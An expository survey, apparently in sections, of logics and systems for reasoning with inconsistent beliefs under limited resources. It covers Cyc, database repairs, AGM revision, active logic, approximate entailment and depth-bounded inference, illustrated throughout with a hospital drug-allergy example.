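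When Cyc moves an assertion to a new context, it also has to carry over the assertion's assumptions. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the example of the rule that you can see other people's noses, which seems to conflict with the rule that you cannot see anything in total darkness. The first rule assumes that there is light, so the conflict disappears if Cyc adds this condition when it imports the rule into the context of darkness.

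This method works well when both statements are true under different conditions, as with the vampires and the noses. But if all four allergy reports describe the same patient in the same week, at least one of them is wrong. Separate contexts can record who made each report, but they cannot determine which report to believe.

### Arguments for and against

Cyc's staff originally gave each assertion a certainty factor, a number expressing how sure they were of it. Lenat explains why they stopped. Someone might give 0.99982 to the claim that you can see a person's nose but not their heart, but they would know only that the figure should be high, not exactly what it should be. Any two numbers can be compared, so giving a rule a number ranked it against all the others, including rules its writer had never considered. People who built expert systems ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal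 place to make one rule override another. This became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

Cyc now treats most assertions as true by default. Its staff can also record that one assertion is less likely than another, and they express likelihood in numbers only where they have statistics. Panton and colleagues list five truth values: true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default and false without exception. Unlike Belnap's four values, these do not include Both.

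When evidence conflicts, Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer. It ranks rules without exceptions above defaults, and specific rules above general ones. Lenat and Marcus imagine a Spaniard named Fred who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc prefers the argument that Fred speaks Basque. If there are strong arguments on both sides and no way to rank them, Cycorp reports that Cyc accepts neither the statement nor its negation.

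Lenat objects to invented numbers, so his objection is weaker where a hospital knows how often its reports are wrong. Suppose each report is independently right 80% of the time and the agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that the patient is allergic. Each report of an allergy multiplies the odds by 4, and each report of no allergy divides them by 4. Three reports of an allergy and one of no allergy therefore give odds of 16 to 1, a credence of about 0.94. Preferring specific arguments to general ones gives no comparable way to combine the four reports.

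### Where Cyc stands now

Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work over four decades, which produced tens of millions of assertions. Cycorp lists applications in healthcare, energy and finance, including one that advises a hospital on staffing. But Cyc is a closed system, so outside researchers have had little chance to test how well its contexts work at this scale.

In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland, an early critic of Cyc, called the project's solutions to its philosophical problems "disappointingly weak" and rejected Lenat's prediction of human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by the early 2000s. That prediction did not come true. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), Cyc has had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, and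 its philosophy has not spread through AI research.

Lenat died in 2023. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus (2023) recalls helping him finish their paper, which proposes combining Cyc with language models so that each can check the other. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* describes the Cyc project as ongoing.

### Repairs and certain answers

Separating contexts requires someone to decide where each statement belongs. In 1999, the computer scientists Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed a way to answer questions from an inconsistent database without repairing it first. Their method considers every minimal way of restoring consistency.

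In the simplest version, a repair is a maximal consistent subset of the database, meaning that adding back any deleted statement would make the subset inconsistent. An answer is certain if it follows from every repair.

The hospital's file has two repairs. One keeps the three reports that the patient is allergic, and the other keeps the report that she is not. Both keep the prescribing rules and the fact about the ward, because only the reports conflict.

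| Question | If the agent keeps "allergic" | If the agent keeps "not allergic" | In every repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she allergic? | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Does she get X? | Yes | Does not follow | Undecided |
| Does she get Y? | Does not follow | Yes | Undecided |
| Does she get X or Y? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the ward on the third floor? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does she have diabetes? | Does not follow | Does not follow | Does not follow |

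This is close to what the nurse would conclude. The agent can conclude "X or Y", which it could not do under four-valued entailment, and it no longer recommends both drugs, as it did under Belnap's instructions. It also keeps all of classical logic, because everything that follows classically from certain answers is also certain.

The method ignores that three reports support the allergy and only one contradicts it. A designer could consider only the repairs that delete the fewest reports. The agent would then delete the one contradicting report and conclude that she is allergic. But this would be a mistake if the three reports were all copied from the same old file.

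The result also depends on how people enter the data. Suppose the only record of the floor is the sentence "she is not allergic and the ward is on the third floor". The repair that keeps "allergic" has to delete the whole sentence, so the floor is no longer certain.

Repairs work poorly for the preface paradox. If the author's 300 assertions are logically independent, deleting any one of them, or the preface, makes the rest consistent, so there are 301 repairs. Each assertion is missing from one repair, so none of the 300 is certain.

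Yet "at least 299 of the assertions are true" holds in every repair, even though her credence in that claim is only about 0.2, given her credence of 0.99 in each assertion. The method makes her too cautious about each assertion and far too confident about the total, because it assumes that no more assertions are false than the inconsistency requires.

### The cost of certain answers

A database can have a huge number of repairs. If 20 patients each have two conflicting entries for blood group, there are 2²⁰ repairs, or more than a million. A program can answer many questions without listing them. For example, to find out whether a patient is certain to have group O, it only has to check that she has an entry and that all her entries give O.

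Other questions look simple but are hard. Suppose one table gives each doctor's room and another gives each patient's room, and both contain conflicting entries. Someone asks whether it is certain that some doctor shares a room with some patient. The answer is no if we can choose one recorded room for each person so that no doctor shares a room with a patient.

Finding such a choice amounts to labelling each room "doctors" or "patients" so that every doctor has a recorded room with the first label and every patient has one with the second. This is a form of propositional satisfiability, with rooms as atoms and labels as truth values, and is still NP-complete. Deciding whether the shared room is certain is therefore coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every database.

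Paraschos Koutris and Jef Wijsen showed in 2015 that every question in a large class is either tractable or coNP-complete, and that a program can determine which by examining the question. Questions in this class ask whether rows matching some pattern exist, and they use each table only once. The database's only rule is that each key, such as a patient's number, should have one row.

For arbitrary propositional beliefs, the problem is probably harder still. To show that an answer is not certain, the agent needs to find a repair that does not imply it, and even checking a proposed repair requires consistency tests. The problem is complete for the class Π₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe contains problems harder than any in NP or coNP. An agent without the resources to check its beliefs for consistency will usually lack the resources for this too.

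### Belief revision

Repairs affect the agent's answers but leave its stored information unchanged. Theories of belief revision instead describe how the agent's beliefs should change when it learns something new. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985.

An AGM agent has a set of beliefs K that already contains everything that follows from it. Write Cn(S) for everything that follows from a set S. Carnielli and Testa describe three operations:

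- **Expansion** adds a sentence p and its consequences, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K − p, removes p. The agent finds the maximal subsets of K that do not entail p, selects those it values most, and keeps only what they have in common.
- **Revision** adds p while keeping the beliefs consistent. The agent removes not-p and then adds p, which gives (K − not-p) + p.

The assumption that K contains all its consequences makes the agent logically omniscient, and it also causes a problem in the hospital example. Suppose the agent believes that the patient is allergic, and therefore that she gets X, and then learns to accept that she is not allergic. It replaces "allergic" with "not allergic" and infers that she gets Y. But AGM also allows it to keep "she gets X", because K does not record that this belief depended on the allergy. The agent could then recommend both drugs.

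The agent may also forget which floor the ward is on. If it believes that she is allergic, it also believes "if the ward is on the third floor, she is allergic", which follows trivially. That sentence and the fact about the floor together entail the allergy, so a maximal subset that does not entail the allergy can keep only one of them. If the agent values all the subsets equally, it loses its belief about the floor. It therefore needs a good way to choose among the subsets, which AGM leaves to the designer.

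Database repairs avoid both problems because they delete only stored sentences and then work out the consequences again.

In classical logic, AGM cannot describe an agent that holds contradictory beliefs for a while before resolving them, because explosion would put every sentence in its belief set K. Carnielli and Testa describe a version that Testa, Marcelo Coniglio and Márcio Ribeiro built on mbC and related logics, in which explosion fails. The agent can add the new report first, and then either remove the old belief or decide which side of the contradiction to give up.

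The second option suits the hospital better. Ordinary AGM revision always accepts the newest information, but here the agent can compare the new report with the three earlier ones and reject it. However, K still contains all its consequences in mbC, so this version helps with contradictions but not with limited resources.

Graham Priest and Koji Tanaka suggested going further and never removing anything, since a paraconsistent logic tolerates contradictions. Carnielli and Testa reply that in these logics a contradiction about certified information still causes explosion, so the agent would then have to give something up.

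### Fragmented minds and joint decisions

People live with inconsistent beliefs without following any of these procedures. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis recalled that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs had been in fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. Cyc works in much the same way, because each query uses only some of its contexts.

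In *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, Johnston (2022) argues that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. Someone might pick up conflicting beliefs about welding from a lecture and never think about welding again, so resolving the conflict would waste effort. Other conflicting beliefs are useful. We think of a table as solid when we put a cup on it, and as mostly empty space when we do physics.

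Johnston concludes that using an inconsistent set of beliefs is often better than forcing the whole set to be consistent. An agent also shouldn't always restrict itself to a consistent part of the set, because that part might exclude something relevant. But Johnston accepts that an agent sometimes has to resolve an inconsistency before it can make a decision.

The allergy is such a case. Suppose the agent keeps the three reports of an allergy in one context and the denial in another, and both contexts inherit the prescribing rules. A query in the first context gives X, and one in the second gives Y. The ward has to treat one patient, so whoever chooses the drug needs a context that includes both, and that combined context is inconsistent again.

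Cycorp suggests presenting both lines of reasoning, so that the user learns that one expert would advise X and another Y, and why. This is useful to a doctor with time to order a test, but it doesn't settle which drug a program should choose if it has to act immediately. Computing repairs of the database adds only the conclusion that the patient should get X or Y.

Using one context would give a definite answer but could be dangerous. A pharmacist who queries the context containing the denial gets the answer Y, with no sign that three reports count against it. Belnap's value Both would at least have shown that the evidence conflicts. If Y contains penicillin, giving it to an allergic patient could kill her, while giving X to a patient who is not allergic may do little harm. A sensible choice depends on how likely and how serious each mistake is, and neither contexts nor repairs represent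 that.

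## Active logic, in which reasoning takes time

Database repairs and AGM revision describe what an agent should believe once it has worked out every consequence of its information. An agent on a hospital ward has to act before then, and time passes while it reasons. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis began designing logics for such agents. In *Step-Logics* (1986), they proposed studying what an agent has concluded at a given moment, instead of everything it could ever conclude.

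*Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990) compares ordinary logic to a "final tray" that collects every theorem with no record of when the agent proved it. If the agent's beliefs are inconsistent, the tray contains every sentence in the language. Other logics limit which conclusions reach the tray, but most treat them as arriving all at once. In a step logic, an early version of what is now called active logic, the effects of a contradiction spread one inference at a time, so the agent has a chance to notice it and respond.

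### The rules

The agent has no beliefs at step 0. At each later step, it applies every rule once to its beliefs from the step before, so it cannot use a new conclusion until the next step. Three kinds of belief concern the reasoning itself. Now(t) means the current step is t, K(t, p) means the agent believed p at step t, and Contra(t, p, not-p) means it believed both p and not-p at step t.

| Rule | At step t | At step t + 1 |
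|---|---|---|
| Clock | Nothing needed | Now(t + 1) |
| Observation | Nothing needed | Whatever the agent observes at step t + 1 |
| Modus ponens | p, and "if p then q" | q |
| Contradiction | p, and not-p | Contra(t, p, not-p) |
| Inheritance | p | p, with two exceptions |
| Negative introspection | p occurs inside a belief but is not itself a belief | not-K(t, p) |

A seventh rule extends modus ponens to general statements, such as "every patient with a positive skin test is allergic".

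Inheritance has two exceptions. The agent does not carry forward its belief about the time, because Now(3) is false at step 4. It also does not carry forward any p that it has just recorded as half of a contradiction. It does keep the record, since it remains true that there was a contradiction at that step.

In negative introspection, the agent records at each step what it did not know at the previous step, because adding "I do not know p" to the beliefs it was still inspecting would change them. There are infinitely many sentences the agent doesn't know, so it considers only those that occur somewhere in its beliefs. The hospital agent never records that it doesn't know whether the patient has diabetes, because nothing in the file mentions diabetes.

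### The hospital example, step by step

Suppose the whole file reaches the agent at step 1. As before, a stands for "she is allergic", x for "she gets X" and y for "she gets Y". The three matching reports become the single belief a. The table leaves out the two prescribing rules, which never change, and the records of what the agent did not know.

| Step | Allergy | Drugs | Ward on the third floor? | New record of a contradiction |
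|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, not-a | None | Yes | None |
| 2 | a, not-a | x, y | Yes | Contra(1, a, not-a) |
| 3 | Neither | x, y | Yes | Contra(2, a, not-a) |
| 4 | Neither | x, y | Yes | None |

The agent notices the contradiction at step 2. Both claims are still present at that step, because the agent had not yet recorded a contradiction when it decided what to carry over from step 1. The fact about the floor carries over unchanged.

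The agent still recommends both drugs long after it has stopped believing either of the claims that led to them. It applied modus ponens to a and not-a before it dropped them, and no rule withdraws the conclusions that followed. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis left tracing such conclusions to future work. The agent's history contains the necessary information, that a was a belief at step 1 and that x first appeared at step 2, but someone has to write the rules that use it.

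Programs called truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, already recorded the justification for each belief and used it to withdraw unsupported conclusions, but they did this separately from the main reasoning process. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis objected that resolving a conflict takes the same knowledge of the world as any other reasoning. Deciding whether to believe a laboratory or a relative, for instance, takes medical knowledge. They wanted one process to handle both ordinary reasoning and conflicts between beliefs.

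In their system, the agent can use a record of a contradiction as a premise. The hospital could add the rule "if the reports about an allergy conflict, order a skin test", and the agent would conclude at step 3 that it should order one, as the nurse would. Belnap's computer could mark the allergy Both, but his language had no sentence that a rule could use to refer to that mark.

If the agent also has a rule against giving both drugs, its choice of drug depends on how the rule is phrased. Suppose the rule is "if she gets X, she does not get Y". At step 3 the agent infers not-y from x, which conflicts with y, and by step 5 it has dropped both y and not-y. It still believes x, so it infers not-y again, but nothing restores y, and it settles on X. If the hospital had written the rule as "if she gets Y, she does not get X", the agent would have settled on Y, even though the two versions are equivalent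 in classical logic.

Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, changed the rules so that modus ponens does not apply to a premise whose negation is also a belief, and contradictory claims disappear one step sooner. Under these rules, the agent recommends neither drug if the whole file arrives at once. The change doesn't help if the denial arrives late. If the agent believes a at step 1, then infers x and receives the denial of a at step 2, it drops both allergy claims at step 3 but keeps x.

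### How a claim comes back

The agent can drop a claim and later believe it again if other beliefs still support it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis show this with a puzzle from the computer scientist Robert Moore, in which someone reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it. I don't know of one, so I don't have one."

Suppose that at step 1 the agent believes that its parents have two sons and that, if they do, it has a brother. It also believes that if it didn't know of a brother a moment ago, it doesn't have one.

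1. At step 2, it infers that it has a brother. It also records that it did not know this at step 1.
2. At step 3, it infers from that record that it has no brother.
3. At step 4, it notes the contradiction.
4. At step 5, it carries over neither claim, but infers again from its parents' two sons that it has a brother.

The denial does not return, because it depended on the agent not having known of a brother a moment earlier, and that is no longer true. This correct result depends on the wording of the default. If the agent instead believes "if it is now step t, then if I did not know of a brother at step t − 1, I have none", it can infer the second half at step t and keep it as a separate belief. The second half was meant only for that step, but the agent keeps using it to conclude that it has no brother. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this the problem of dangling time parameters, and they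 had no general solution.

In the hospital example, the same mechanism would favour whichever side the agent had inferred. If the file contained a positive skin test and a rule linking the test to the allergy, the agent would infer a again after each contradiction, but the bare denial would not return. This seems less reasonable when the roles are reversed, because a denial inferred from one old form would override three doctors' direct reports. If both sides had such support, both would keep returning, and Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept that the agent would then have to investigate the beliefs behind them. How it should do so depends on the subject, since a hospital might trust a recent test over an old record, while a historian might prefer the older document.

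### What follows from inconsistent beliefs

The 1990 rules avoid explosion largely because there are few of them. If we added the two inferences in Lewis's argument for explosion, the agent could infer "she is allergic or she has diabetes" at step 2, while it still believed not-a, and "she has diabetes" at step 3. A designer who wants more rules therefore needs to know which ones are safe.

*On the reasoning of real-world agents* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2005) offers a definition of consequence for this purpose. It starts from the idea that an inconsistent set of beliefs seems consistent to an agent until the agent notices the inconsistency. The paper models this oversight as a failure to recognise that two occurrences of a sentence are the same sentence. For beliefs about the world, the definition works roughly as follows.

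1. Give a number to each occurrence of an atom in the agent's beliefs. Occurrences of an atom with different numbers count as unrelated atoms.
2. If the numbered beliefs include a sentence and its negation, remove both and record the contradiction.
3. A conclusion is a one-step active consequence if, for some choice of numbers, it is true on every valuation that makes the remaining beliefs true.

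Further steps repeat the procedure on the results. When beliefs about the world are consistent, their active consequences are the same as their classical ones.

An arbitrary q does not follow from p and not-p in one step. If the two occurrences of p have different numbers, some valuation makes both beliefs true and q false. If they have the same number, the agent removes both beliefs, and only the record of a contradiction follows.

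But Johan Hovold, in a master's thesis at Lund University, showed that explosion returns after two steps, because the agent discards the numbers after each step. Suppose it believes that the patient reacted to penicillin, that if she reacted, she is allergic, and that she is not allergic. In the first step, it treats the two occurrences of "she reacted" as different sentences, which makes its beliefs consistent. From "she is not allergic", it infers "if she is allergic, she has diabetes", since a material conditional is true whenever its condition is false. In the second step, it treats the two occurrences of "she reacted" as the same sentence, but treats the denial of the allergy as a statement about something else. It can now infer that she is allergic and, using the conditional from the first step, that she has diabetes.

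The 2008 version of the semantics makes the numbers permanent. Once the agent has treated two occurrences as different, it can no longer combine them, so Hovold's derivation fails. The agent can also infer much less, and Anderson and colleagues admit that it could soon run out of interesting conclusions. They suggest that a practical agent could go on discarding the numbers as long as it lacks the rule that derives a conditional from the denial of its condition. They leave open which larger sets of rules would be safe.

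The definition also barely reflects how long reasoning takes. A single step includes every classical consequence of the numbered beliefs, and the 2008 paper proves that further steps add nothing new about the world. An agent that matched the definition exactly would be logically omniscient about any consistent set of beliefs after one step. Anderson and colleagues describe how to build such an agent with truth tables but do not consider it practical. The semantics limits what an agent may infer, and the delays come from the rules a designer chooses.

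For the hospital file, that limit allows more than some agents can infer. After the agent removes a and not-a, the two prescribing rules still imply "X or Y", so "X or Y" counts as a one-step consequence. An agent whose only rule for such inferences is modus ponens will never derive it. The semantics also cannot express the rule about ordering a skin test, because its language does not allow conditionals about contradictions.

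### Deadlines and working systems

The original reason for including the current time among the agent's beliefs was to help it plan against a deadline. In the standard example, Nell is tied to a railway track and Dudley has to save her from an approaching train. Every second he spends planning leaves him less time to act. In *Stop the World! I Want to Think!*, Perlis, Elgot-Drapkin and Miller (1991) argue that planners should therefore treat planning as one of the agent's actions.

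The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests treating a step as about a tenth of a second. Suppose the train is ten seconds away, and running to the track and untying Nell takes eight seconds. Dudley has 100 steps and needs 80 of them to act, so he must start running by step 20. A planner that ignored the time it spends planning might take 30 steps to find the best plan, and then be too late to carry it out. Dudley can compare Now(t) with his deadline as he plans, and settle for the best plan he has at step 20. If he discovers a contradiction at step 15, he may do better to set it aside than to resolve it.

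The 1990 paper posed this problem without solving it. Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis then developed a version of active logic in which each step of reasoning uses up time (*Thinking takes time*, 1995). *Quotation for Real-Time Metacognition* (2020) cites Nirkhe's 1995 work as an application to real-time planning.

Perlis's group built a reasoning program called the Active Logic Machine, or ALMA. *Modeling Time and Meta-Reasoning in Dialogue via Active Logic* (Perlis, Purang and colleagues, 1999) describes using active logic for conversations between people and computers, where a program has limited memory and must fit new information into reasoning already under way. Anderson and colleagues report "significant practical success" with ALMA, but their paper is about semantics and does not measure that success.

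*An Analysis of the Deliberation and Task Performance of an Active Logic* (Herron and Josyula, 2023) compared six sets of rules for choosing actions in an agent that had to find a target within a time limit. The baseline let the agent repeat actions unnecessarily, while the other five prevented this and gave it different amounts of knowledge. Herron and Josyula concluded that the agent needs a balance between boldness and caution. All six versions used active logic, so the experiment helps in choosing rules for such an agent but doesn't compare it with agents of other designs.

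### Contradictions that the agent misses

To check a new belief p, an active-logic agent only looks for not-p among its current beliefs. The work grows in proportion to the number of beliefs, so the check takes far less computation than a full consistency test, but it finds only direct contradictions. If two beliefs conflict only through a chain of ten rules, the agent needs ten steps to derive the contradiction and another to notice it.

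An agent may never detect some contradictions among its beliefs. Suppose it believes "if she is allergic, she needs a test", "if she is not allergic, she needs a test" and "she does not need a test". The first two together imply that she needs a test, which contradicts the third. But if the agent believes neither that she is allergic nor that she isn't, it can't apply modus ponens to either conditional, so it never finds the conflict. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept this as part of realistic reasoning. The conflict does little harm while the agent isn't using these beliefs, but the agent may tell someone that she does not need a test.

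The set of beliefs also grows, because the agent records its own reasoning at every step, and applying every rule to a larger set takes longer. Its clock counts steps, so if the steps get slower, Dudley's twenty steps may no longer fit into two seconds. (NARS, a reasoning system designed for agents with limited resources, instead divides its time between tasks.) The 2008 implementation moved beliefs older than a set age into a searchable log file. This keeps the steps short, but a belief in the log can contradict a current one without the agent noticing. Cherniak described the same trade-off in human memory.

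Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis conjectured that there is a powerful and natural class of step logics in which an agent always regains consistency after receiving finitely many contradictory beliefs. They called this the acid test of their approach. The hospital trace suggests that the test is too weak. By step 3, the agent's beliefs about the patient are consistent again, unless the hospital has a rule against combining the drugs, but the agent still recommends both.

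A small group now does the research on active logic and seems to have produced little in 2025 and 2026. *Diasynchronic Logic* (Brody and Perlis, 2022), one of the more recent papers, sketches an agent that has only one thought at a time, so it has to choose which consequence of its beliefs to consider next. The group has also published a C version of ALMA, mclumd's *C-based Active Logic MAchine*, which lets a user add beliefs and run the reasoning one step at a time.

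## Logics that limit how far an agent infers

An active-logic agent believes whatever its rules have produced so far, so its beliefs depend on how long it has been running. Other researchers model a limited reasoner without tracking time. They define a consequence relation that is weaker than the classical one and that an agent with modest resources can compute in full. The agent is then taken to believe only what follows under that relation. Some of these logics also tolerate contradictions, while others only delay the point at which a contradiction lets the agent infer every statement.

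### Explicit and implicit belief

*A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (Levesque, 1984) distinguishes an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds and can use, from its implicit beliefs, which are everything that must be true if its explicit beliefs are.

Levesque modeled implicit belief with the possible worlds of earlier logics of belief, in which every sentence is either true or false but not both. He modeled explicit belief with situations, which can leave an atom without a value or make it both true and false. An agent explicitly believes a sentence when every situation compatible with its beliefs supports that sentence. Situations work like Belnap's set-ups, so explicitly believing A guarantees explicitly believing B exactly when A entails B in the four-valued logic FDE.

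Given only the hospital's two prescribing rules and no reports, the agent implicitly believes that the patient gets X or Y, because she is either allergic or not, but it does not believe this explicitly. Once the conflicting reports arrive, no possible world fits its beliefs, so it implicitly believes everything, including that she has diabetes, though it still does not explicitly believe that she does.

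Levesque wanted a notion of belief that a program could compute. If the beliefs and the question are conjunctions of clauses, the program only has to compare clauses, as with FDE. But rewriting an arbitrary sentence in that form can make it exponentially longer.

The agent is too weak a reasoner because it can explicitly believe a and "not-a or x" without explicitly believing x. It is also too strong, because it believes every FDE consequence of its beliefs, however long or pointless. For example, if it believes that the patient is allergic, it also believes that she is allergic or has diabetes. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) requires an agent to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it, so an agent that has never come across diabetes lacks the second belief. But awareness doesn't measure effort, and neither logic describes what the agent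 gains by thinking for longer.

### Approximate entailment

Marco Schaerf and Marco Cadoli's "Tractable Reasoning via Approximation" (1995) lets the designer adjust an agent's reasoning by choosing a set S of atoms. The agent reasons classically about only those atoms, and the rest can be treated in two ways.

| Assignment | If p is in S | If p is outside S |
|---|---|---|
| S-3 | Exactly one of p and not-p is true | At least one is true, and both may be |
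| S-1 | Exactly one of p and not-p is true | Neither is true |

To test whether a conclusion follows from some clauses, the agent adds the negation of the conclusion and looks for an assignment that makes everything true. If no S-3 assignment does, the conclusion follows classically, because every classical valuation is also an S-3 assignment. If some S-1 assignment does, the conclusion does not follow classically, because an atom in S makes each clause true, and any classical valuation that agrees with that assignment on S makes the clauses true as well.

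So the agent can rely on a yes from S-3 and a no from S-1. If it gets neither, it adds atoms to S and tries again. When S contains every atom, both tests are the same as the classical one. *Approximate Inference in Default Logic and Circumscription* (Cadoli and Schaerf, 1994) applies the same technique to two logics for rules with exceptions.

Finger and Wassermann's *Approximate and Limited Reasoning* explains how to run the S-3 test. If the conclusion's atoms are all in S, the agent can delete every clause that mentions an atom outside S, since it can always make such a clause true. It then tests the remaining clauses classically, using a truth table of at most 2^|S| lines, where |S| is the number of atoms in S.

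The hospital's rules are the clauses "not-a or x" and "a or y". To check whether the patient gets X or Y, the agent adds "not-x" and "not-y".

- If S = {x, y}, both rules mention a, so the agent deletes them. The remaining clauses, not-x and not-y, are consistent, so the agent has no answer yet.
- If S = {a, x, y}, all four clauses remain. They are inconsistent, so "X or Y" follows.

The second test needs a table of eight lines, and it would still need only eight if the file contained a million other facts.

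A reliable "no" requires a larger S. In the S-1 test, the agent deletes the atoms outside S from each clause, and the test fails if this empties a clause, so S must contain at least one atom from every clause in the file. To show that diabetes does not follow from the rules and the fact about the ward, the agent can use S = {x, y, floor, diabetes}. The remaining clauses are x, y, "the ward is on the third floor" and "she does not have diabetes", which are consistent. If the file held a million other facts, S might have to be very large.

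When the conflicting reports about a arrive, the designer has to decide whether to put a in S. If a is outside S, the contradiction does no harm, but the agent can no longer infer "X or Y" from the rules. If a is in S, no S-3 assignment fits the file, so every sentence follows. Finger and Wassermann compare this with da Costa's logics, where marking a statement as consistent has the same effect. S-1 doesn't help either, because every sentence follows classically from an inconsistent file, so the S-1 test never rules any of them out.

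Finger and Wassermann also point out that Schaerf and Cadoli give no general method for choosing S, so the agent has to guess. They extend the logic beyond clauses and provide a proof method that suggests which atoms to add. In the hospital example, the program could have found a by looking for rules that mention X and Y. In a large file, though, following such links might soon add most of the atoms to S.

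### Counting nested assumptions

Schaerf and Cadoli limit which atoms an agent reasons about. *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* (D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, 2013) instead limits how many temporary assumptions the agent can make at once.

A puzzle by Levesque shows what such an assumption does. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not. If she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her, and he is married. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (Baldi and Hosni, 2022) cites a report that more than 80% of people get this wrong, mostly by answering that it cannot be determined.

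To solve the puzzle, you have to suppose first that Anne is married and then that she isn't, without knowing which is true. D'Agostino and colleagues call such suppositions virtual information, and define an argument's depth as the number of them nested inside one another.

- A conclusion follows at depth 0 if the agent can reach it with simple rules and no suppositions. These rules include inferring B from "A or B" and not-A, and not-A from "if A then B" and not-B.
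- A conclusion follows at depth k + 1 if there is some sentence B such that the conclusion follows at depth k when the agent adds B to its premises, and also when it adds not-B.

In the basic version, B has to be part of one of the premises or of the conclusion.

If the agent has the hospital's rules but not the reports, it knows neither a nor not-a at depth 0, so it cannot apply either rule, and "X or Y" does not follow. At depth 1, it can suppose that the patient is allergic, infer that she gets X, and so infer "X or Y". It can also suppose that she is not allergic, infer that she gets Y, and reach "X or Y" again. The conclusion holds in both cases, so the agent can accept it without the suppositions.

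D'Agostino and colleagues prove that inference at each fixed depth can be decided in polynomial time. If the premises and the question contain n symbols in total, depth 0 takes time proportional to at most n². For depth k, the bound is n^(k+2) if the agent can use suppositions only to reach the final conclusion directly. The bound is n^(2k+2) if the agent can also use suppositions to establish intermediate results and reason further from them.

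With 1,000 symbols, and ignoring constant factors, these bounds are 10⁶ steps at depth 0, 10⁹ or 10¹² at depth 1, and 10¹⁵ or 10²⁴ at depth 3, depending on the version. These are worst cases, but they suggest that an agent with a large file will seldom have time to search far beyond depth 1.

Every classical inference can be made at some depth, and the depth needed is never more than the number of atoms, because an agent that makes nested suppositions, taking each atom as true and then as false, covers every line of the truth table. But unless satisfiability is tractable, no fixed depth is enough for all inferences. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines a similar hierarchy for a language with "all" and "some".

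### Whether depth measures effort

Making suppositions only as a last resort has some practical support. The logician Gunnar Stålmarck patented a method for checking logical truths that applies simple rules for as long as possible before it splits into cases. D'Agostino and colleagues report that it has been useful in industry for verifying critical properties of systems. Its success shows that the strategy works on many real problems, but not that depth predicts how long a problem takes.

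Depth does not measure the length of an argument or the search for a useful supposition, though both can require a lot of computation. A chain of a million applications of modus ponens has depth 0, but an active-logic agent would need a million steps to complete it. Because the file is so short, it is easy to see that the hospital agent should consider the allergy. But to establish that a conclusion does *not* follow at depth 1, an agent may have to try every sentence it is allowed to suppose.

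Depth also depends on which sentences the agent may suppose. D'Agostino and colleagues show that if the agent can use any sentence in the language as a supposition and as an intermediate result, depth 1 already gives all of classical logic. The negation of each axiom in a standard system leads to a contradiction at depth 0, so the agent can prove every axiom at depth 1. It can then derive everything else by modus ponens, which adds no depth. A proof of depth 1 could therefore be extremely long. Depth is informative only if the system's designer restricts which sentences the agent may use, and D'Agostino and colleagues leave the choice of restriction to the designer.

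The designer also has to choose k. A fixed bound is the same however much an answer matters, so an agent limited to depth 0 misses "X or Y" even if a patient's treatment depends on it and the agent has an hour to spare. A more sensible approach would be to start at depth 0, keep the results, and go deeper while there is time. But the agent would have to judge whether another level is worth the wait, and the logic includes no method for doing so.

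The puzzle about Anne suggests that people find it hard to make even one supposition, though Baldi and Hosni offer this only as a plausible explanation. The puzzle also leaves out whether Anne is married and includes "cannot be determined" as an answer, which may mislead people who could easily have considered both cases.

### Contradictions that appear at a greater depth

Limiting depth does not protect an agent from a direct contradiction. Both steps of Lewis's argument for explosion use depth-0 rules, so the hospital's four reports imply every statement at depth 0. D'Agostino and colleagues' procedure returns yes to every question as soon as it finds a contradiction. A programmer could easily make it report the contradiction instead, but the agent would still need a way to continue.

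In *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites*, D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas combine the two kinds of limit by defining depth for FDE, LP and K3. Their agent tracks evidence for a statement separately from evidence against it, so a glut does no harm, and inference at each fixed depth is tractable. The agent can never infer more than FDE allows. If the hospital's rules are material conditionals, it therefore cannot conclude "X or Y" at any depth.

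An indirect contradiction may go undetected at low depths. Suppose the hospital has no reports about the allergy yet, but a second guideline has added two rules to the original two, forbidding X for patients who are allergic and Y for patients who are not. At depth 0, the agent can't apply any of the four rules, so its beliefs are consistent and it correctly answers that the ward is on the third floor. At depth 1, it can suppose that the patient is allergic, which leads to both X and not-X, or that she isn't, which leads to both Y and not-Y. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so the agent's beliefs are inconsistent at this depth.

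The depth-0 agent has drawn every conclusion within its limits, and none of them conflict, so calling it irrational would be harsh. An agent is at fault for missing a contradiction only if it had the means to look for it. Cherniak's minimal standard would excuse the depth-0 agent for the same reason.

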